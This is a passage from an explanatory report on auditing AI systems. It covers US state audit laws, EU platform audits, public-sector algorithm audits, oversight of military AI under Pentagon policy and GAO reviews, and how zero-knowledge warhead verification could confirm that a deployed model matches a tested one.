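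SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency must publish criteria for granting the status and procedures for revoking it. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. The office's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* announced a state commission that would write voluntary safety standards, but the enacted law has working groups instead. An early version of the bill would have given developers of certified systems a defence against lawsuits over injury or damage, and a later one would have given them a presumption of reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case. Limiting an audit's legal weight seems wise while nobody knows how often such audits miss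 a serious fault.

Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering, starting in 2029. Auditors can't evaluate systems they materially designed or ran, and they can't assign anyone who worked on the audited subject for the auditee in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they received. This rule could be quite valuable, because it makes auditors write down what the auditee refused to show them. But the report goes to the auditee, and the law doesn't require the auditee to publish it.

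The bill's limit on auditors taking jobs with the organizations they audit became weaker before it was enacted. The April 2025 version barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The enacted text only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's independence rules if they follow those of their profession.

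Whether an AB 1405 audit covers training data depends on other laws. If the lender built its own chatbot, AB 2013 would require a public summary of the training data, and an auditor who checked the controls behind that summary would probably be doing a covered audit. The auditor could report that the lender has a procedure for listing its datasets. Checking whether the list is complete, or whether the lender had a right to the data, would take further work that AB 1405 doesn't require.

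The Illinois Act is the first in the United States to require yearly third-party audits of AI developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the Daily Herald. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which requires it to follow its own framework.

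The audit therefore depends heavily on what the developer promised in its framework. If the developer committed to testing before each release whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, the auditor can look for those tests, but there is less to check if the framework is vague. The auditor might examine training data or a model's workings, but doesn't have to give an opinion on either. The Act doesn't cover the invented lender because its model is too small.

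The Act gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and take no copies. It has 30 days to publish the report and a summary, and must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. The lead auditor signs the results. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

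But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whom to hire the following year. The two Californian laws also allow this. All three laws contain sensible conflict-of-interest rules, but Gujarat already had similar rules when nearly a third of its audits were false. None of the three requires random assignment of auditors, payment from a common fund or repeat checks.

### Europe's platform audits

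Since 2023, the European Union has required something similar of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, they must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet their duties under the Act, such as removing illegal content and assessing risks to society. The auditor may not sell related services to the company in the 12 months before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or charge fees that depend on the result.

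These audits come closer to examining decision logic than the American ones do. Platforms have to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, so an auditor can compare the explanation with the system. The yearly risk assessment has to consider algorithms and data practices, but the Act doesn't require an auditor to establish which data a model was trained on or where that data came from.

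The auditor gives a conclusion on each duty (positive, positive with comments, or negative) and an overall opinion. Under the European Commission's audit rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and several contained a negative overall opinion even though the platform had passed on most duties. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones of most interest to the public.

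The first reports at least show that auditors will fail a client who pays them. They don't show how many failures the auditors overlooked, because nobody systematically repeats the tests as the engineers did in Gujarat. The platform also supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, so it has some influence over the standard as well as the choice of auditor.

### Mandates before standards

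Opponents of these laws argue that they require a service that hardly exists. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told the California Senate in 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources. Bramwell (2026) likewise writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist".

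People who favour outside assessment concede much of this. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, describe AI assurance as an "emerging field". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) finds that few existing resources examine both how a company built a system and what the system does. Its prototype includes interview questions for staff, a table of who is responsible for what, and a scoring guide that covers both how a system was built and what it does.

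Supporters reply that demand for audits will produce auditors. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Senate that people move into new markets to fill a void and that a state registry would help them. There is some time for this, because Illinois audits don't start until 2028 and California's registry isn't due until 2029. An American government report that the Senate committee quotes suggests that, until standards are agreed, auditors should show their work so that others can evaluate it.

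Experience elsewhere partly supports both sides. New York required bias audits but set a minimal standard, and some of the resulting audits used random numbers in place of real scores, which is roughly what the objectors predict. But waiting for standards wouldn't be enough. Gujarat's auditors had standard procedures, laboratory methods and professional qualifications, and these didn't make them honest. If legislators wait for the profession to mature before deciding who pays auditors, the profession may by then be organized around pleasing its clients, and the payment arrangement may be much harder to change. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026 for much the same reason.

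Brundage and colleagues list several ways to fund audits, including fees from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payments from customers in high-stakes sectors. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk, but only for the losses they cover, and a lender's policy may not cover unlawful data or unfair loan refusals. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these options yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

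### Assurance levels and certificates

Until standards arrive, readers at least need to know how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels would indicate this, and the higher levels have stricter rules on independence.

| Level | Evidence about training | What could still escape the auditor | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's statements about its training process | Any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–600,000 |
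| 2, moderate | Samples of training logs and parts of the data | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Waiting periods between jobs, income from several clients | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | The training data, with cryptographic records | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion between several parties | Payment from someone other than the auditee | Several million dollars a year |
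| 4, very high | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several separately chosen teams | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, the auditor takes the company's word for which data it used. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the minimum for frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, though they acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call first-level work an audit. Under their rules, an Illinois audit that the developer pays for could never exceed the second level, however much the auditor saw.

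The levels describe how much work an auditor does, and the costs are rough guesses. Nobody has measured how often an audit at each level misses a serious problem, so "high" is a judgement about methods that companies have not yet tried at full scale.

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, requires certifiers to have AI expertise. It builds on the general rules for certifiers, which forbid them to sell management-system consulting and require yearly follow-up visits. These rules address competence and some conflicts of interest, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

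ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for the management systems themselves, does address training data, including its quality and provenance. It would require the lender to have a process for recording where its data came from. The certifier would check that the process exists and that staff follow it, perhaps by looking at a few examples. If the broker lied about consent, the lender could record the false information through the approved process and still keep its certificate.

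### An auditor that needs no invitation

Public auditors avoid most of these problems when they audit governments. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch state's spending and operations, chooses its own subjects, has a legal right to the information it needs and publishes its findings. Its budget comes from the state, and a ministry can't replace it with a more lenient auditor.

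In 2021 the court published a framework for auditing algorithms. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and computer security, and raises ethical questions in each area. The court then applied the framework to nine algorithms that government bodies were using. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that only three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, unauthorised access and poor control over the algorithm's performance. The police system for predicting where crimes would occur failed on several points. Two other bodies had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the suppliers on who was responsible for what.

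Unlike the American laws, the framework included the model and its data in the audit's scope from the start. It also gave government bodies a published list of criteria before the auditors arrived, which partly addresses the complaint about missing standards. But meeting a basic requirement, such as having a procedure to check for bias, doesn't prove that the algorithm's decisions are fair. Proving that would take the kinds of evidence that Amsterdam's welfare pilot produced.

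The court returned to the subject in 2024 with a survey of AI across central government. Seventy organisations reported 433 systems, of which about 5 per cent were in the public Algorithm Register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. An auditor who relied on the register would have missed nearly all of the systems, but the court could ask each organisation directly.

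The court can't fine a ministry or switch off an algorithm, so it relies on parliament and public pressure to get ministries to act on its reports. The nine algorithms it audited are a small share of those in use, and private lenders are outside its remit. A financial supervisor with similar powers could audit lenders, choosing which ones to examine, paying its own staff and publishing what they find.

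## Classified and military systems

A public auditor like the Netherlands Court of Audit can demand documents and publish what it finds. That is much harder with armed forces and intelligence agencies, which classify much of the evidence an auditor would need.

An army that buys a model to mark military vehicles in drone footage could make six claims like the lender's: that it obtained the footage lawfully, that the vendor trained the model on that footage alone, that the footage resembles the places where the army will fight, that the model doesn't mistake tractors for military vehicles because they are green, that its error rates are within set limits, and that the version on the drones is the one the testers examined. Most methods for checking these claims work as well on a secret system as on an open one, but secrecy changes who can use them and what everyone else learns.

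| | The lender | The army |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Anyone the lender or the law admits | People whom the government has cleared and who need to see the particular files |
| What they see | What the contract or the law provides | What their clearance covers, which may exclude the most sensitive programmes |
| What they may publish | What the contract or the law allows | What a classification review lets through |
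| Who can check them | A second auditor, a court, sometimes a journalist | Another cleared body, if there is one |

The government decides who gets a security clearance, so it influences the choice of auditor even when it doesn't pay the fee. It also decides whether publishing a finding would harm national security, even when the finding would embarrass the government. But the reasons for secrecy are often good. If a model misses vehicles under a certain kind of netting, an enemy who learned this would use that netting to hide them. The error rates that would best help the public understand the system are also the most useful to an enemy, so they are likely to be among the first findings withheld.

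### Legal exclusions and weapons reviews

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. If the vendor of an exempt vehicle detector also sold it to a police force, the police's use could still fall under the Act. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence altogether. It also lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these still comply with international law, including human rights law.

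Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

The state chooses its own reviewers and doesn't have to publish the result, so the review is internal, not a third-party audit. It also depends on reliable test results. A lawyer deciding whether the vehicle detector can tell an ambulance from an armoured carrier needs to know how often it confuses them in the weather and terrain where the army will use it. That error rate may change if the vendor retrains the model.

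### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. As of March 2026, the department had last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, realistic testing, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the department can waive some of these reviews.

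An auditor would have trouble using "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a criterion. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That vagueness is reasonable in a policy that covers everything from missile defence to small drones. But before an audit could test the criterion, someone would have to define it for each weapon, for example by requiring that an operator see every target for at least 30 seconds and be able to cancel the strike.

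The directive's categories are also hard to apply. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. An auditor with the complete flight logs would be able to establish what the swarm did, but not whether it had broken the rule.

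Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on orders as well as engineering. Just Security reports that drones from the defence company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but that its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to strike. An auditor could learn the drone's capabilities by examining it, but would need to know the unit's orders and practice to determine what it is allowed to do.

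Software that recommends targets may fall outside the directive, which exempts systems that are not weapons. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets in parallel, so the rate doesn't prove that anyone rushed, but an auditor would want to know how long each person spent on a target and how often they rejected one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the directive should cover any software that can select and engage targets, because the lethal decision is increasingly made in such software.

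On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists a classified annex among the documents the memorandum calls for, so outsiders may be unable to read some of the criteria, let alone the evidence. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. The department, which can rewrite or waive its own directive, would need Congress's permission to waive those requirements.

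The public also doesn't know how often the Pentagon has applied the directive. In 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Even just the number of weapons reviewed and the number that failed would help outsiders judge whether the review is a real obstacle.

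### Testers and inspectors general

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to evaluate their own purchases, and the director reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. This is about as close as a military comes to an outside auditor with full access. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, and to stop using contractors. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. The services do run their own tests, but their testers answer to the services.

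Testers also have less time. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department's January 2026 strategy set up a board that can waive testing requirements not imposed by statute, and required new frontier models to be adopted within 30 days of release. NSPM-11 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to carry it out and provided no money for it. Kane and Chaudhry don't oppose speed and think many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they object that soldiers will stop using a model if nobody has worked out where it fails.

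The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal investigator, published a redacted 2025 evaluation of how the department's chief AI office governs and buys AI. The evaluation shows that such an office can examine AI policy and make some of its findings public. But the inspector general's independence is limited. The secretary of defense can stop the inspector general from pursuing an audit that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, although Congress must be told. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

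### Intelligence overseers

Three countries have overseers who can go into intelligence agencies and read classified files. Their work is relevant to whether an agency obtained its data lawfully, but none reviews weapons as such.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose office inspects the intelligence agencies and whose fellow judges approve their most intrusive warrants. A 2024 law gave the agencies a simpler procedure for keeping large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The government wanted this partly so that the agencies could train AI on the data. A judge approves the categories of data beforehand, so someone outside the agency considers at least some training data before its use. The commissioner reports every year to the prime minister, who can withhold parts of the report from publication.

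The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, has direct access to the computer systems of both the civilian and the military intelligence service. In 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it issued a binding ruling that the services had kept five bulk datasets for too long and had to delete them. Bits of Freedom had never seen the datasets, but its complaint led to a legal decision by people who had.

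Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can review the national security work of any federal department and has a legal right to see almost everything except cabinet secrets. In its public reports, it has complained of slow and incomplete access at Canada's signals intelligence agency. A right to information is less useful if the audited organization's own staff do the searching, as METR's researchers found at OpenAI.

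These overseers mostly ask whether an agency followed the law, so they are fairly good at verifying where data came from but less good at verifying whether a model works. An agency could have a lawful warrant for every record and still train a model that flags the wrong people.

### The October 2026 study

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for the US Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon carries out its "Responsible AI" policy, which rests on six tenets from 2021. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. They thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

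GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, among them the Army, the Navy, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command, and asked each about one use of AI. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, mentions weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. The answers, as EconoTimes reports them, came from the summer of 2025:

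| Question about the chosen system | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the department's tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone monitor its outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

The three who didn't know may not have been in charge of monitoring. But an auditor who got the same answer from the lender would record a gap in control, because monitoring is unlikely to change anything if the responsible office doesn't know about it.

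The study can't show how common these gaps are. GAO warned against generalising from ten cases. Even if it had drawn them at random, finding gaps in four out of ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent across the department's systems.

*Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and that the Air Force said vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The council that coordinates the policy didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said that working together could have eased problems they had during that time. By February 2026 the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles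 to keep pace with department’s ambitions*), and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

These findings all concern governance. GAO checked whether requirements, oversight bodies and monitoring plans existed, but it didn't test a model, trace any training data or measure an error rate. The presence or absence of these safeguards doesn't show how well a system works, including how often it might mistake buses for missile launchers.

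### Can a secret audit persuade the public?

Sceptics can argue that a classified audit gives the public no reason to trust a system beyond the trust it already has in the institution behind the audit. The argument goes like this:

1. The public can't see the evidence.
2. The public can't judge how well the auditor examined it.
3. Nobody independent of the government can repeat the work.
4. A conclusion that outsiders can't check is worth only as much as the word of whoever issued it.

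Published summaries slightly weaken the claim about evidence. GAO's study gave the public new numbers, and anyone can check next year whether the count of 29 unfinished tasks has fallen or risen. But a summary contains only what passed classification review. If it leaves out the error rates, readers can't tell whether they were good, bad or never measured. A military auditor could state, as METR and OpenAI did, that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, and the absence of such a statement would then be informative.

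The public's ability to judge the auditor's work depends on who the auditor is. A government could give security clearances to a few university researchers whose methods and past mistakes are already public. They could describe how they tested the vehicle detector, including how many images they used and who chose them, without giving the results. They would still need permission to publish, and the government could withdraw their clearances. If they resigned in protest, the public would notice but might never learn why.

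Legislative auditors are the best candidates for independently repeating an audit of a classified system. GAO belongs to Congress, so the secretary of defense can't dismiss its head or cut its budget. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO picked four AI activities to examine in depth from a classified list of more than 200 at the Pentagon. Outsiders couldn't have made that choice because the department is exempt from the inventories of AI uses that other federal agencies have to submit, as GAO notes in another report. Opposition members of Congress can also read classified findings and have a strong reason to object if those findings hide problems. But they rarely have the time or technical staff to rerun a test, and GAO is still part of the government.

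The last premise is roughly true, but some institutions' word is much more reliable than others', and the public can often find out which. If you think the vehicle detector is equally likely to be sound or to have a serious fault, the effect of a clean report depends on how often the auditor would find and publish such a fault. If it would do so nine times in ten, a clean report raises the odds that the detector is sound from even to 10 to 1. If it would do so half the time, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, and if never, they stay even. An institution's record of publishing unwelcome findings helps the public estimate that rate. By this measure, the Dutch committee that ordered the deletion of five datasets has earned more trust than a review process whose officials won't name any weapon they have examined.

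The argument against secret audits succeeds when the department that owns the system does the review, but it is much weaker when the reviewer is a body with its own powers and a public record. It would also help if the auditor published a cryptographic fingerprint of the classified report on the day it was finished. When the government declassified the report decades later, historians could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. Knowing this would give the auditor a reason to be careful now.

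### What a vendor can see

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that even the company that made a model may be able to verify little about how the military uses it.

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon's January strategy had called for models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to GAO. Talks broke down in February, and the department then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and on 13 October it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, Bot Mutiny reports. Meanwhile, on 1 May, the department had raised the number of frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according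 to Kane and Chaudhry.

In the dispute, the government argued that a company that objected to a war might switch off or alter its model during an operation. Anthropic replied in court filings that it could not do this on classified networks and could not see what military users typed. If that is right, the company also had no direct way to learn whether anyone had crossed its two lines. NSPM-11 has since required agencies to make sure that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without federal knowledge and approval, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government.

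A fingerprint of the weights could show whether anyone has altered the model since Anthropic delivered it to the government. Checking how people use the model is harder. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in February, said it could verify that the military respected its limits by running its own safety filters and keeping cleared staff involved. That is better than a contract alone. But a request to rank 40 vehicles by military importance looks the same whether it comes from a training exercise, a strike that a commander will approve or a weapon that will fire by itself. To tell these apart, the vendor would have to see what happened after the model answered, and the military is unlikely to share that information.

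The military has the opposite problem, because it sees how a model is used but not how it was made. GAO's April report found that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get it quickly, and that officials then couldn't hold vendors accountable for what they delivered. Officials later added performance measures to the contracts but were still asking for more training on data rights. An auditor of such a system would need both the vendor's training records and the military's operational logs. If the contract gives access to only one of these, the auditor can't test claims that depend on the other.

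### What full access cannot supply

Some of the evidence an auditor would want about a weapon was never collected, so access to classified records can't supply it. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that its Patriot missiles had stopped most of the Iraqi Scud missiles they engaged. GAO investigated with access to the Army's records and reported in 1992 that only about 9 per cent of the engagements had strong evidence of a destroyed warhead. The others hadn't necessarily failed, but nobody had collected the data that would show what happened.

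Military records of air strikes can be wrong about whether civilians died. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq and reported in the New York Times Magazine in 2017 that one in five had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures implied about one in 157. The coalition judged many strikes from the air, where a house full of fighters can look like a house full of relatives. If an army trained or tested a targeting model on assessments like these, an auditor with every file could confirm that the model agreed with the records, but not how often it was right.

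Outcomes are missing for rejected targets as well as approved ones. When an operator rejects a target, nobody visits the building to find out who was inside. A lender can fill this kind of gap by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but an army can't bomb rejected targets at random to check whether the rejections were correct.

No one can collect data on an enemy that hasn't yet fought. If an auditor tests a vehicle detector on 3,000 images and finds no errors, the bound on its error rate holds only for vehicles like those in the images. The next opponent may have different vehicles, in a different climate, and will try to make them hard to recognise. FEMA officials expected a milder problem, with no one trying to hide anything, when they bought a model that finds damaged buildings in aerial photographs. They told GAO that it would probably lose accuracy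 in regions unlike those it was trained on.

CSIS proposes that the American military experiment with autonomous systems in its own training exercises and evaluate the results systematically. Soldiers playing the enemy can be inventive and would probably find faults that a fixed set of images would miss. The outcomes of an exercise are also known, because the organisers know where every vehicle was. But an exercise still relies on a guess about how a real opponent would behave, so an honest audit report would state which opponents the testers had imagined.

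### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear arms control has a harder version of the secrecy problem. When two countries agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector from one has to confirm that the other's warheads are real without learning how they are built, and neither side trusts the other's equipment.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a solution and explains it with marbles. The host has two cups and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. If each cup holds 30, the host secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both hold 100, so the inspector learns only that the cups matched.

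If the host cheats by putting 30 marbles in one cup and 20 in the other, the buckets must start with 70 and 80 for both totals to reach 100. The host has to guess which cup the inspector will pour into which bucket, and a wrong guess gives totals of 110 and 90. The host has a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding detection in one round, but only a 1 in 32 chance, about 3 per cent, over five rounds.

In the real protocol, the cups are a warhead known to be genuine, called the template, and the object under inspection. A beam of neutrons passes through each one and leaves a pattern on an array of detectors, which the host has secretly preloaded with the opposite pattern, like a photographic negative. If an object matches, the two patterns add up to the same count everywhere, apart from random noise, and the inspector sees a blank image. The noise also reveals nothing, because it depends only on the total.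 The detectors need no electronics, so there is no stored measurement to steal. If the object doesn't match, the image may reveal something about the design, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations, and in 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated it in a laboratory using patterns of small metal cubes. The method did not require anyone to trust the host's word, and it shows that outsiders can sometimes learn from secret evidence without seeing it.

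The identity check is the easiest part to apply to AI. Unlike warheads, files can be exactly identical, so a suitable cryptographic fingerprint can replace the neutron beam. A cleared laboratory could test the vehicle detector and publish a commitment to its weights, and an inspector could later confirm that a drone carries the same version without seeing the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle also show how the hidden model scored on a test.

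A match is worthless if the template is fake, so inspectors could take theirs from a randomly chosen missile on duty, assuming a country wouldn't rely on dummies. For the same reason, an inspector checking the army's detector should take the reference copy from a randomly chosen unit in the field rather than from the office that prepared for the visit.

Other parts of the warhead comparison don't apply to AI models. The treaty is concerned with whether a warhead is genuine, and a match establishes that. A match between two models shows only that they are the same, so if the tested version mistook ambulances for armoured carriers, the copy on the drone will too. Warheads are also scarce and hard to make, so inspectors can count them. But a government could show an inspector one approved copy of the detector, run a different one on another thousand drones, and replace the approved copy an hour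 after the inspector left.
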